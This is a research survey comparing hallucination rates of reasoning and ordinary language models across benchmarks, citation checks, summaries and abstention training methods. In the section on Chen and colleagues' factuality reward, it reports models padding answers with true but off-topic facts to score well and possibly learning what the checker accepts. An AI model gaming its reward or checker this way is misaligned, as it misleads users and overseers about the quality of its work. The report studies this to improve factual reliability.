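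The collapse on HaluEval after fine-tuning probably reflects a problem with answer format rather than a loss of knowledge. The developers' finished version of the model, Qwen3-14B, scores 70.7% with thinking off and 5.5% with it on, although the weights are the same. Random answers to yes-or-no questions would score about 50%, so with thinking on, the model must often have failed to answer in a form that the scoring program accepted. The measure of transfer also depends heavily on single tests. CoQA accounts for about seven eighths of the positive score that the reinforcement-learning copy received on the non-reasoning tests.

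The version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* presented in 2026 at ICML, a machine-learning conference, explains the gap between the two methods differently. According to its abstract, gains carry over when a model trains on text it has generated itself, even if the training is supervised, and the damage comes from imitating another model's text.

Two of the model pairs also appear in Yao and colleagues' study of factual accuracy. Combining the two sets of results gives more direct evidence about recall.

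| Starting model → reasoning model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B → DAPO-Qwen-32B | 10.7% → 57.0% | 33.8% → 52.5% | 9.7% → 5.9% | 64.1% → 58.5% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base → Qwen3-14B | 13.0% → 79.0% | 42.6% → 65.0% | 7.8% → 5.2% | 60.6% → 62.3% |

Two models improved at mathematics without a matching improvement in factual recall. DAPO-Qwen-32B became five times as accurate on AIME but less accurate on both factual tests, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. Qwen3-14B gained 66 points on AIME but less than 2 on TriviaQA, and it got worse on SimpleQA.

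### General ability and hallucination rates

In November 2025, Artificial Analysis's general Intelligence Index combined the results of ten tests, including AIME 2025, LiveCodeBench and GPQA Diamond. Jackson and colleagues compared the index with AA-Omniscience and concluded that general ability did not reliably predict strong knowledge or a low hallucination rate. MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b did well on the index but had poor net scores on AA-Omniscience because they guessed so often. Llama 3.1 405B, an older model without a reasoning trace, had a better net score than Kimi K2 Thinking and Grok 4 Fast, which were more capable overall.

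Models from 2026 differed just as much. The June 2026 blog post *Bigger models are not the way* (arrowtsx.dev) quotes Artificial Analysis figures that put the open model GLM-5.2 only 4 points behind GPT-5.5 on the general index. Yet its hallucination rate was 28%, compared with 86% for GPT-5.5. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44 on the index and had a hallucination rate of 94%. GLM-5.2 therefore gave false answers to at most 28% of all questions, compared with about 37% for GPT-5.5.

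The post attributes hallucination to the size of the models, but its figures don't support that very well. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion weights and GLM-5.2 has 753 billion. The post estimates that Claude Opus 4.8 has between one and two trillion, yet its hallucination rate was only 36%.

The post also describes a coding task with contradictory requirements. The program must run a loop that reads data without ever pausing, but it can do its other work only when the loop pauses. DeepSeek V4 Pro reasoned for almost four minutes and wrote the program anyway. GLM-5.2 identified in 12 seconds that the loop would block everything else. This is only one example, but it shows that a model can write fluent code without detecting that the request is impossible.

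As of December 2026, the answer depends on the measure of reliability. Claude Fable 5.2 leads on accuracy and net score, but two Gemini 4 models and the tiny LFM3-1.7B have the lowest hallucination rates, so general ability is still a poor guide to how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer. The relation between general ability and net score is less clear. Artificial Analysis plots net score against its current index, which combines nine tests, but does not give a correlation.

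Unlike most tests in the 2025 index, some newer tests of ability penalize false statements. Harvey LAB-AA v1.1, which Artificial Analysis built with the legal AI company Harvey, consists of 120 legal tasks. A document submitted for a task gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement.

### Failures on easy questions

A model that proves difficult theorems can also fail on prompts that most people find easy. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 such prompts in *Humanity's First Exam*, arranged in groups of four closely related prompts. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

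The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly in single attempts, but they passed an average of 85.8% of the prompt groups when they had to succeed in every attempt at every prompt in a group. They could solve all the groups at least some of the time, so they had the ability but did not apply it consistently. The weakest of the 18 models had a gap of 80 points between what it could do at least once and what it could do every time.

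The errors seem to cluster on certain prompts. If each group required 16 correct responses, from four attempts at each of four prompts, a model with an independent 97% chance of success on each attempt would pass only 61% of the groups. The actual figure is much higher.

This is evidence of uneven reliability, not of factual hallucination. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than with text and symbols. Kelly and colleagues chose prompts where failure would look absurd, and built each group around a prompt that at least one of five models had failed at least once in four attempts. Ordinary easy questions would probably produce fewer errors.

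### Where general strength does help

Stronger models have nevertheless become much more accurate about facts. The best accuracy on the original AA-Omniscience questions rose from 39% in November 2025 to 67% by September 2026, according to Jackson and colleagues' leaderboard. Models also improved at mathematics over that period, but that may not be why their factual knowledge improved, since larger models also store more facts.

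Greater knowledge did not stop the models from guessing. Claude Fable 5.1, the most accurate model in September, had a net score of 43, so it answered about 24% of the questions incorrectly. That is nearly three quarters of the questions it did not get right.

Knowledge also helps a model search for information it lacks. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model has to interpret an acronym in a question before it can search for the answer efficiently.

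Reasoning helps most directly when a question combines several facts, as in the FRAMES question about who won the Oscar for costume design sixteen years before Leonardo DiCaprio won for best actor. A model must retrieve the year of DiCaprio's win, 2016, subtract sixteen to get 2000, and retrieve the name of that year's costume design winner, Lindy Hemming, who won for *Topsy-Turvy*. A model that can retrieve both facts may still fail if it has to answer at once. Thinking raised GPT-5's accuracy so much on FRAMES because the benchmark contains questions like this. But reasoning guarantees only the subtraction. If the model retrieves the wrong year for DiCaprio's award, it will name the wrong costume designer even though its arithmetic is correct.

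Reasoning can also rule out a correct answer when it starts from a false premise. For example, gpt-oss-20b discarded the correct year of Mylopoulos's award because it reasoned validly from a false date.

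## What happens in long answers, summaries and conversations with web search?

Tests such as SimpleQA check one fact at a time, which makes answers easy to grade but leaves out most of what people use chatbots for. Someone who asks for a biography gets dozens of facts in one answer. A summary is unfaithful if it adds something that isn't in the source, even if the addition is true. A chatbot with web search can look up facts it didn't learn in training, but it may misreport what it finds.

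### Checking a long answer claim by claim

No reference answer covers everything that a biography might correctly say. Researchers therefore have a language model split the answer into claims that are each true or false on their own, such as a place of birth or the year of a prize. A program runs a web search for each claim, and a model judges whether the results support it. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, use a checker of this type called VeriScore. If it extracts *T* claims and finds support for *F* of them, then

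precision = *F* / *T*

and the hallucination rate is the remainder, 1 − *F*/*T*.

If the checker finds support for 4 of the 5 claims in a short answer, the answer's precision is 80%. A long answer with 40 of its 50 claims supported has the same precision but contains 10 unsupported claims instead of 1. Long answers are also much less likely to be free of errors. If each claim independently has a 98% chance of being right, an answer with 5 claims has a 90% chance of being entirely right, and one with 50 claims has a 36% chance.

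The easiest way to raise precision is to include fewer facts, since an answer containing only the model's highest-confidence fact will usually score 100%. Chen and colleagues therefore also report *F* itself to measure how detailed an answer is.

An unsupported claim may still be true. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) points out that an older checker, SAFE, reads only the snippets that a search service returns. It can reject a true claim because the evidence is in a table or footnote further down the page, or accept a false one because a snippet is vague. VeriScore uses the same search service, so it may share the problem.

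The choice of checker can affect the hallucination rate of long answers more than the choice of model, so rates are comparable only when the same checker produced them. On LongFact-Objects, a set of prompts about specific objects, VeriScore found no support for 25% of DeepSeek-V3's claims. OpenAI used o3 with web access as its checker and counted about 1% of GPT-4o's claims on prompts of this kind as false. Most of this gap probably comes from the checking, because two general-purpose models of the same period are unlikely to differ that much.

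### Reasoning models in long answers

Chen and colleagues, mostly at Meta, ran two reasoning models and their non-reasoning counterparts on six sets of prompts that call for long factual answers. The table gives the averages.

| Non-reasoning → reasoning model | Precision | Supported claims per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B → QwQ-32B | 51.4% → 38.3% | 21.9 → 27.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 55.0% → 44.7% | 30.7 → 27.0 |

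Both reasoning models had lower precision on all six sets. QwQ gave more supported claims as well as more unsupported ones, which resembles OpenAI's explanation for o3. R1 gave fewer supported claims than V3, and a larger share of its claims had no support, so that explanation does not fit it.

This is surprising, because Yao and colleagues found that R1 was more accurate than V3 on the short questions in both SimpleQA and TriviaQA. A short question fixes which fact the model has to recall, and the model can use its whole trace to recall it. In a long answer, the model also chooses which facts to mention, and R1 may more often choose details that it doesn't know. This could explain why its gain on short questions did not carry over to long answers.

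Chen and colleagues suspect that training is to blame, since the rewards for reasoning models mostly concern mathematics and code. Comparing finished models can't confirm this. They did, however, test whether a reward for factual long answers would help, using

reward = *F* / (*T* + 1) + *λ* log(1 + *F*) + *μR*

The first term is close to precision, and the second rewards detail. *R* is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to one by the original model, and 0 otherwise. An answer in the wrong format earns −1. *R* is included because a model can score well on the first two terms without answering the question. In an early experiment, when a model was asked who Leon Wildes was, it said that he was an immigration attorney and that it had few details about his work, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

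The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model without built-in reasoning, to write a reasoning trace before its answer. They first fine-tuned it on the most precise of its own responses, then applied reinforcement learning with different weights in the reward. The last column shows how often GPT-4o, as a judge, preferred the trained model's answers to the original's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred to original |
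|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | – |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (*λ* = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (*μ* = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (*λ* = 0.01, *μ* = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (*λ* = 0.1, *μ* = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The version with the highest precision gave the least popular answers, because it had learned to pad them with true but general statements. Chen and colleagues' main version used the precision and relevance terms and left out the detail term. Its answers still contained more supported claims than the model's answers had before training. One reason may be the "+ 1" in the first term, which prevents division by zero but also lowers the scores of short answers. An answer with a single supported claim scores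 1/2, while one with fifty supported claims scores 50/51.

The bonus for relevance is only 0.1, so an off-topic answer with 50 true claims would earn 0.98, while a relevant one with 30 supported claims out of 40 would earn 30/41 + 0.1, or about 0.83. The bonus was still enough in this experiment, perhaps because the model's attempts at a question rarely differed that much.

The number of unsupported claims per answer halved, although about a third of the claims still had no support. No people checked the results. Training used a faster version of VeriScore, and the final test used the original, so the model might have learned what this kind of checker accepts. The experiment also started from a small ordinary model, so it does not show that the same reward would work on R1.

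### Summaries of a supplied text

A statement in a summary counts as a hallucination if the supplied text doesn't support it. The best-known comparison comes from Vectara, which sells software that answers questions from a customer's own documents and includes hallucination detection. Vectara therefore has a commercial interest in both the problem and its detector, HHEM. HHEM is a model that reads an article and its summary and scores the summary from 0 (unfaithful) to 1 (fully consistent).

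In early 2025, Vectara's *DeepSeek-R1 hallucinates more than DeepSeek-V3* reported hallucination rates of 14.3% for R1 and 3.9% for V3. Vectara also tried a method from Google that averages the judgments of general-purpose language models, and ran the same tests on GPT-4o and o1.

| Judge | DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | GPT-4o → o1 |
|---|---|---|
| HHEM 2.1 | 3.9% → 14.3% | 1.5% → 2.4% |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% → 4.4% | 1.5% → 1.0% |
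| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2.0% → 3.1% | 1.4% → 0.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2.7% → 3.9% | 1.9% → 1.4% |

With the other judges, R1's rate was only about one and a half times V3's, and o1 did better than GPT-4o. Vectara concluded that it was too early to say whether reasoning makes summaries less faithful.

R1's typical summary was about as faithful as V3's, with a median HHEM score of 0.91 compared with 0.93. But R1's scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 0.23 compared with 0.06, so the difference in hallucination rates came from a minority of summaries with low scores.

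A second post, Vectara's *Why does Deepseek-R1 hallucinate so much?*, examined what R1 added to its summaries. One article named the hosts of *Weekly Idol* without saying where the show was from, and R1's summary described it as a South Korean television show. Another described plants in "an elaborate grow house", and R1's summary identified them as cannabis. Both additions were correct, and Vectara calls such cases "benign" hallucinations, which readers would find acceptable or even welcome.

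To find out how common benign hallucinations (true additions that aren't in the article) were, Vectara had five people examine both models' summaries of 50 articles for which HHEM had flagged only one of the two. They found hallucinations in 46 of R1's summaries and 19 of V3's. The hallucinations were benign in 33 of R1's summaries and 7 of V3's, which leaves 13 harmful ones for R1 and 12 for V3. Because Vectara selected articles on which the models differed, these counts do not give an overall rate. But true additions made up almost the whole gap in the sample, and R1 may simply be more likely to add outside information to a summary.

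Whether that matters depends on the use. Few readers would object to "South Korean", but a lawyer who needs a summary of a police statement might object strongly to "cannabis" if the officers had written only "plants".

Vectara also tested whether R1's reasoning was responsible. When it gave R1's traces to V3 and asked for a concise summary, V3's rate was 3.3%, slightly lower than without them. Telling V3 to think step by step lowered its rate to 1.5%. So the content of R1's traces doesn't seem to cause the additions. The additions probably come from how DeepSeek's training shaped the way R1 writes its final answers, though Vectara says it can only guess at this.

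The human labels also explain why the judges disagreed. Two of the general-purpose judges that Vectara tried on the R1 summaries matched the human labels only 14% and 17% of the time. Approving every summary would have matched 4 of the 50 labels, or 8%, so these judges evidently let most of the true additions pass. A third, which checked each summary sentence by sentence, reached 78%. HHEM scored highest at 88%, which Vectara presents as a reason to use it, but rejecting every R1 summary would have scored 92%. On V3's summaries, HHEM only narrowly beat the best alternative, 70% to 67%.

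Vectara has since acknowledged limitations in current detectors. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* introduces FaithJudge, which shows a judge model examples of hallucinations that people have marked and also covers question answering and descriptions of data. Vectara also moved its leaderboard to a larger, harder set of texts, which it uses to test models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. R1's 14.3% comes from the easier test in early 2025, so newer models' scores can't be compared with it.

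### Conversations with citations

Fan and colleagues designed HalluHard to more closely resemble how people use a chatbot on a difficult subject. It has 950 starting questions, 250 each about legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 about programming. Another language model writes the user's two follow-up questions based on the conversation so far. The graders expect a citation for each factual claim, except in programming, where sources are rare.

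The judge then looks up the cited source, including the full text of PDFs when it can get them. A claim counts as a hallucination if the source doesn't exist as described or doesn't support the claim. In one example, a model cites the SimpleQA paper, which is real, for the claim that the test covers time-sensitive knowledge. The paper requires answers that do not change over time, so checking only that the paper exists would have missed the error.

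For programming, the judge looks for packages, functions and options that don't exist, such as a "read_jsonl" function in the data library pandas. A single one makes the whole response count as a hallucination.

The table shows some of the results from the paper, published in February 2026.

| Model | Average | Programming | Legal | Medical | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, thinking off | 58.8% | 36.8% | 46.4% | 72.7% | 79.4% |
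| GPT-5.2, thinking on | 53.8% | 32.2% | 33.5% | 74.0% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.2, thinking and search | 38.2% | 15.8% | 35.6% | 48.8% | 52.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 25.7% | 44.8% | 85.6% | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 30.2% | 29.0% | 33.0% | 29.2% | 29.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking off | 75.8% | 67.8% | 56.4% | 89.0% | 90.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking on | 76.8% | 74.6% | 55.7% | 88.1% | 88.6% |

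By mid-2026, GPT-5.4-Thinking had a hallucination rate of 46.8% without search on the HalluHard leaderboard, and the open model GLM-5.2 had a rate of 74.8%. GLM-5.2 tends to abstain on the short questions in AA-Omniscience, where its hallucination rate was 28%, but this seems to help little when a user asks for a detailed answer with sources.

A true claim counts against a model if the citation is wrong, and a model without search has to cite from memory, so these rates do not mean that three quarters of what GLM-5.2 writes is false. Half of the research questions are also about papers with 5 to 30 citations, which few other texts would discuss.

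The judge makes mistakes too. Two postgraduates spent about ten hours checking roughly 120 claims from the research questions. They agreed with each other 92.5% of the time on whether the source supported a claim. The judge agreed with their consensus 87.9% of the time, compared with 81.8% for SAFE.

Thinking lowered GPT-5.2's hallucination rate by 5 points on average and made no real difference to DeepSeek-V3.2's. Longer thinking had no consistent effect. On the legal questions, GPT-5.2's rate was 46.4% without thinking, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Claude Opus 4.5's rate stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every level. Both models cited more sources as effort rose, which gave them more chances to get a citation wrong.

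In the three subjects with citations, hallucination rates rose as the conversation went on, and between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared in later ones. The model receives the whole conversation each time, including its own mistakes, and apparently treats those mistakes as correct. In programming, the rate fell. Those conversations tended to start with a broad request and narrow to a single function, which leaves less for the model to invent.

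### What web search changes

Accounts of HalluHard differ on how much search helps, partly because the paper is inconsistent. Its introduction gives a hallucination rate of about 30% for both Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 with search. The results table supports that figure only for Claude, whose average rate fell from 60.0% without search to 30.2% with it. GPT-5.2's fell from 53.8% to 38.2%.

The averages also combine subjects where search had very different effects. Search cut Claude's rate on research and medical questions by more than 50 points. The rates for GPT-5.2's legal answers and Claude's programming rose by 2 and 3 points respectively, changes small enough to be due to chance.

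For the research questions, Fan and colleagues counted missing or incorrect sources separately from sources that did not support the claim.

| Model | Source missing or incorrect | Source does not support claim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, thinking on | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2, thinking and search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

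Search mostly eliminated invented references. But more than half of GPT-5.2's claims still went beyond their sources, and a reader who clicks the link and finds a real paper on the right subject may not check further. Fan and colleagues note that the models could not open PDFs from the links they found, so they might cite a paper after seeing only its abstract or a description of it. GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often, while Claude relied more on encyclopedias, whose text is easier to retrieve. Claude's lower rate may therefore be due as much to its choice of sources as to using them more accurately.

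In OpenAI's tests of long answers, the effect of browsing also depended on the subject. Browsing cut o3's rate of false claims by about three quarters in biographies, but by only about a quarter in answers about broad concepts. Biographies contain many dates and places that may appear only once or twice in a model's training data, and a single web page often contains all of them.

### Do closed-book results still matter?

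A chatbot's score without search may be a poor guide to its accuracy with search. Fan and colleagues report that GPT-5 with thinking and search gets 95.1% of SimpleQA right, and since about 3% of the questions are faulty, few real errors remain. Search can also change how models rank. HalluHard reports that GPT-5.2 with thinking had a lower hallucination rate than Claude Opus 4.5 when neither used search, but a higher rate when both did.

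A model that can search still has to decide when to search, and it may not do so if it is confident in a wrong answer.

A smaller experiment by Fan and colleagues suggests that such misplaced confidence is more likely with real but obscure subjects than with invented ones. They asked models without search 350 short questions. Some were about artworks and papers that the researchers had made up, and others were about real but obscure ones, such as works by little-known artists in local galleries. The models abstained more often on the invented items and hallucinated more on the real ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that obscure items appear in the training data just enough to make a guess look worthwhile, whereas invented ones don't appear at all. With thinking on, GPT-5.2 abstained considerably more, especially on obscure items, but DeepSeek's model abstained less.

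Closed-book accuracy matters less once a model can search, because the search can supply the missing fact. How often a model guesses still matters, since it may guess instead of searching. The most common failure in HalluHard is finding a real source and misstating what it says. Neither measure covers this failure, which can only be detected by checking answers against their sources.

### Public chatbots, asked every day

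In most of these tests, models answer each question once, or a few times in quick succession. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, is asking leading AI models the same questions every day. In a trial it ran earlier in 2026, models made dozens of major errors when assessing false claims, according to Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust*.

Full Fact published the first results in October 2026, in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. Over ten weeks, its fact checkers and data scientists collected answers to 22 questions, from simple factual queries to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. People, not a judge model, compared the answers with reference answers written by Full Fact and scored them for factuality, transparency about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency, and "civic responsibility", which includes giving balanced information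 on political questions.

Many of the answers were accurate, and no model repeated the central falsehoods about the sensitive subjects. The errors were often of a kind that SimpleQA excludes by design. Some chatbots gave an outdated figure or policy as current. Several described a rule that applies in one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied in all four nations. Such an answer may mislead someone in Scotland about what they are entitled to, even if it matches a real source word for word.

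Full Fact found clear failures of consistency in only a handful of cases, including one in which a model stopped giving a coherent answer. A test on a single day could easily miss these failures. If a chatbot gets a question wrong one day in seven, someone who tests it once has an 86% chance of seeing the right answer, while daily tests over ten weeks would catch about ten wrong answers on average. Daily testing alone can't show why an answer changed. The answer may vary by chance, the company may have updated the model, or a chatbot that searches the web may have found a different page.

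Twenty-two questions are too few to estimate how often a chatbot misleads the public in general, and Full Fact chose some of them because they were contested. But people act on the answers to these questions, and someone who asks about voter ID usually asks only once, on the day they need to know.

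## What lowers the rate, and what does it cost?

A model can give fewer false answers by getting more questions right or by abstaining more often. Abstaining more often usually loses some right answers too, because no model can perfectly separate its wrong answers from its right ones. Researchers have tried penalizing errors, adding unanswerable problems to training, allowing web search, correcting the reasoning itself, and making models act on doubts they already express.

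### Rewarding true steps

Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, compared six ordinary models with their reasoning counterparts. The reasoning model did worse in every pair on all three tests. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, DeepSeek-V3 answered 53.0% truthfully and its reasoning counterpart, R1, 45.2%. The paper appeared at the NeurIPS conference as *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More*.

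The comparison supports that title only in part. In four of the pairs, the reasoning model was trained only to imitate R1's traces, so its own reinforcement learning can't be the cause. On HaluEval, which here asks which of two answers is correct, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 11.6%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, probably because of the same answer-format problem that affected Huan and colleagues' results. OpenAI's o1, which Li and Ng also tested, beat GPT-4o on all three tests.

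Li and Ng blame reinforcement learning that rewards only right answers, and derive three ways in which it could go wrong. The updates are noisy. If *p* is the chance that an attempt is right, the typical deviation of an update from the average, relative to that average, is

√((1 − *p*) / *p*)

This is 1 when *p* is 50% but about 10 when *p* is 1%. On hard questions, most attempts therefore teach the model nothing, and a rare success changes it abruptly. The model also has to keep its answers varied (high entropy) to find one that earns a reward, and most of these answers are false. Finally, training can get stuck at a false optimum. A model that always gives the same wrong answer earns 0 every time, so no update pushes it toward the right one.

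These arguments are better at explaining why training might fail to remove false answers than why it would add new ones. Only the argument about varied answers predicts an increase, and it assumes that training needs the extra randomness but doesn't show how much is needed.

Their remedy, FSPO, also rewards the sentences in the trace. The model makes eight attempts at a question that comes with Wikipedia passages. HHEM, Vectara's hallucination detector, then compares each sentence of the trace with the passages. A sentence scores 1 if they support it, −1 if they contradict it, and 0 if they do neither, as with "Wait". The reward for an attempt is

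reward = (1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0) + average sentence score

Suppose an attempt reaches the right answer in four sentences, and the passages support two and contradict one. Its reward is 1 + 1/4 = 1.25. Comparing the eight rewards gives each attempt an advantage, say +0.8 for this one. Ordinary training would apply +0.8 to every token. FSPO reverses the sign for the contradicted sentence, so training makes that sentence less probable even though the answer was right. If an attempt did badly, FSPO also reverses the sign for its supported sentences, which makes them more probable.

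Li and Ng trained three models on 2,000 questions of this kind and about 8,000 mathematics problems with the usual reward. HalluQA is a Chinese test of truthfulness, and MATH-500 is a mathematics test.

| Model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | HalluQA | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.2% → 58.4% | 48.0% → 83.0% | 39.5% → 52.0% | 35.7% → 75.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.7% → 54.0% | 38.4% → 64.7% | 32.0% → 50.0% | 51.6% → 74.7% |
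| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 26.4% → 41.1% | 36.7% → 67.1% | 12.2% → 42.0% | 33.1% → 68.3% |

Some of these gains would have come from any reinforcement learning on the same data, but in Li and Ng's test with Qwen2.5-7B, FSPO still beat ordinary reinforcement learning on HaluEval and MATH-500. They do not report how many answers were lost to abstention. The method also needs reliable passages for its factual training questions, and *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* notes that most such remedies depend on external knowledge. Training on 8,000 factual questions instead of 2,000 lowered scores on both benchmarks.

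### Using direct answers as a check

Wang and colleagues, who found that thinking corrects some answers and spoils others, devised a training method that needs only the right answer to each question. In MARGO, the model makes six attempts with thinking on and two with it off. A right answer earns 1 and anything else −1, with a small bonus for correct formatting. Each attempt's advantage depends on the average of all eight rewards, so the direct answers help set the standard for the reasoned ones. Ignoring the formatting bonus and the usual division by the standard deviation, a reasoned attempt gets

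(reward − thinking average) + ¼ × (thinking average − direct average)

The second term is the regularization. Suppose three of the six reasoned attempts are right, for a thinking average of 0. If both direct answers are right, the second term is −0.25, so a right reasoned attempt gets +0.75 instead of +1, and a wrong one gets −1.25 instead of −1. If both direct answers are wrong, the second term is +0.25, which raises the score of every reasoned attempt by that amount. The mixture also helps when all six reasoned attempts fail. Ordinary training can't learn from them because their scores are identical, but a right direct answer adds a different score to compare them with.

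Qwen3-4B's average accuracy with thinking on six factual tests rose from 22.8% to 25.5%, and Qwen3-8B's rose from 27.6% to 29.6%. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same questions added only 0.5 and 0.3 points. Average scores on mathematics competitions rose slightly. Wang and colleagues trained the 4B model on 5,660 of 76,523 TriviaQA questions, chosen because thinking clearly helped or clearly hurt on them. A random selection of the same size brought almost no gain.

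The 8B model's gain on SimpleQA Verified seems too large. After training, the model answered 44 more of the benchmark's 1,000 questions correctly, but only about 34 more on the full SimpleQA, which includes those questions. Part of the gain may come from chance or from differences between the two answer keys.

MARGO gives "I don't know" a reward of −1, the same as a false answer, so it does not teach the model to abstain. If the 8B model never abstained, its error rate across all questions would have fallen only from about 72% to 70%.

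### Acting on doubts the model already has

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied why reasoning models sometimes write down a reason to abstain and then answer anyway. It tested five open models on the unanswerable mathematics problems from *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. One problem is to evaluate an expression containing an undefined operation, ⊗.

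Many traces repeated themselves until they reached the 10,000-token limit. When the researchers interrupted these traces at each "wait" and asked for an immediate answer, the model abstained at least once in more than half of them. Repeated interruptions give a model many chances to abstain, so this alone is weak evidence that it recognized the problem as unanswerable. But the researchers also trained a probe to separate answerable from unanswerable problems using the model's internal state. By the end of the trace, the probe's accuracy was above 80% for most models.

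This remedy leaves the model's weights unchanged. When the probe's estimate passes a threshold, the system inserts a warning that the problem may lack information and tells the model to say "I don't know" if it does. The table shows the results for three models.

| Model | Abstained | False answer | Unfinished | Accuracy on answerable problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9% → 60.9% | 27.8% → 15.7% | 55.3% → 23.4% | 62.0% → 60.9% |
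| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1% → 73.9% | 25.0% → 14.8% | 53.9% → 11.3% | 69.7% → 67.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% → 75.3% | 16.6% → 12.4% | 36.3% → 12.3% | 60.9% → 61.6% |

The loss of right answers was small, but the benefit was also limited. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B abstained on 53 more problems per hundred, but only about 10 of those abstentions replaced false answers. The rest replaced unfinished traces, which would not have misled anyone.

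Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, reviews many other methods that don't change the model's weights, and shows how improving one measure can worsen another. One method favors words that become more probable when the model reads a supplied passage. If the passage contains a wrong date, the method can favor that date, making the answer more faithful to the passage but less factual. Another method removes doubtful claims from a draft or makes them more general, which can make the answer less informative.

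Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, built the habit of abstaining into the weights with a single training example. It asks for the cost of a 36-minute payphone call at 20 cents a minute after the sixteenth minute, but omits the rate for the first sixteen. A frozen copy of the model serves as teacher. The teacher receives an instruction to answer if the question is answerable and otherwise abstain. The student, which gets no instruction, writes 32 attempts at the problem. At every token, training moves the student's probabilities toward those the teacher would assign after the same text, by reducing

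Σ *p*(student) × log (*p*(student) / *p*(teacher))

summed over all possible next tokens. Ten rounds of this complete the training, and nobody has to tell the model the answer or even that there isn't one.

The test had 744 questions, about 340 answerable and 404 not. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages for Qwen3-4B.

| Version | Right answers | Correct abstentions |
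|---|---|---|
| Original model | 308 | 190 |
| Original model with the instruction | 307 | 302 |
| Trained on 1,120 mixed problems | 306 | 310 |
| Trained on the payphone problem | 296 | 348 |

The instruction alone led to 112 more correct abstentions and one fewer right answer. Training on the payphone problem added another 46 correct abstentions but lost 11 more right answers. It worked better than training on 1,120 problems, probably because many of those were answerable, so the student's and teacher's outputs already matched on them.

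Not every example works. When Li and Gu supplied the missing rate, the gain disappeared. They also ranked 599 unanswerable problems by how much the student and teacher disagreed at the start, and the two lowest-ranked problems barely changed the results. But the payphone problem, ranked 541st, outperformed the top two, so the ranking does not reliably identify the best example.

### What abstention costs

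The gap in the payphone problem is visible, but a factual question gives no sign of whether the model has the answer. *DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tests this harder case with 1,000 questions about the video game Minecraft. For 300 of them, the answer appears only on wiki pages created after March 2025, and the models can consult only earlier pages. One question asks how many armor points copper horse armor provides. The right answer is 4, but the older pages cover only leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armor. Llama 3.3 70B, without any pages to consult, answered 8. Qwen3-32B answered 0, on the grounds that the item did not exist. The paper counts such denials as errors because the model has no way to rule out that the item has been added.

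They included three small models trained to abstain. Two versions of Trust-Align learned to answer only from supplied documents. Abstain-R1 was trained with reinforcement learning to say "I don't know" and then state what information is missing, which the user might be able to supply. All three are based on Qwen2.5 models.

After training, the two Trust-Align models abstained on 89.3% and 89.7% of the unanswerable questions, up from 35.7% and 57.0%. But they attempted only 43.6% and 42.7% of the answerable ones. The table converts the published percentages into approximate counts and treats a partly correct answer as half right and half wrong. The last column subtracts both kinds of error from the right answers.

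| Model | Right answers (of 700) | Wrong answers (of 700) | Failures to abstain (of 300) | Right minus errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 405 | 265 | 129 | +11 |
| Trust-Align 7B | 172 | 127 | 31 | +14 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 344 | 339 | 193 | −188 |
| Trust-Align 3B | 159 | 146 | 32 | −19 |
| Abstain-R1 3B | 314 | 198 | 37 | +79 |

Trust-Align 7B made about 236 fewer errors than its starting model but also gave 233 fewer right answers, which is almost no gain if errors and right answers are weighted equally. Trust-Align 3B did improve by this measure, but its score was still below the 0 that a program would get by always abstaining. On answerable questions, abstaining at random would have done almost as well, since 52.2% of the answers Trust-Align 3B still attempted were right, barely more than its starting model's 50.3%.

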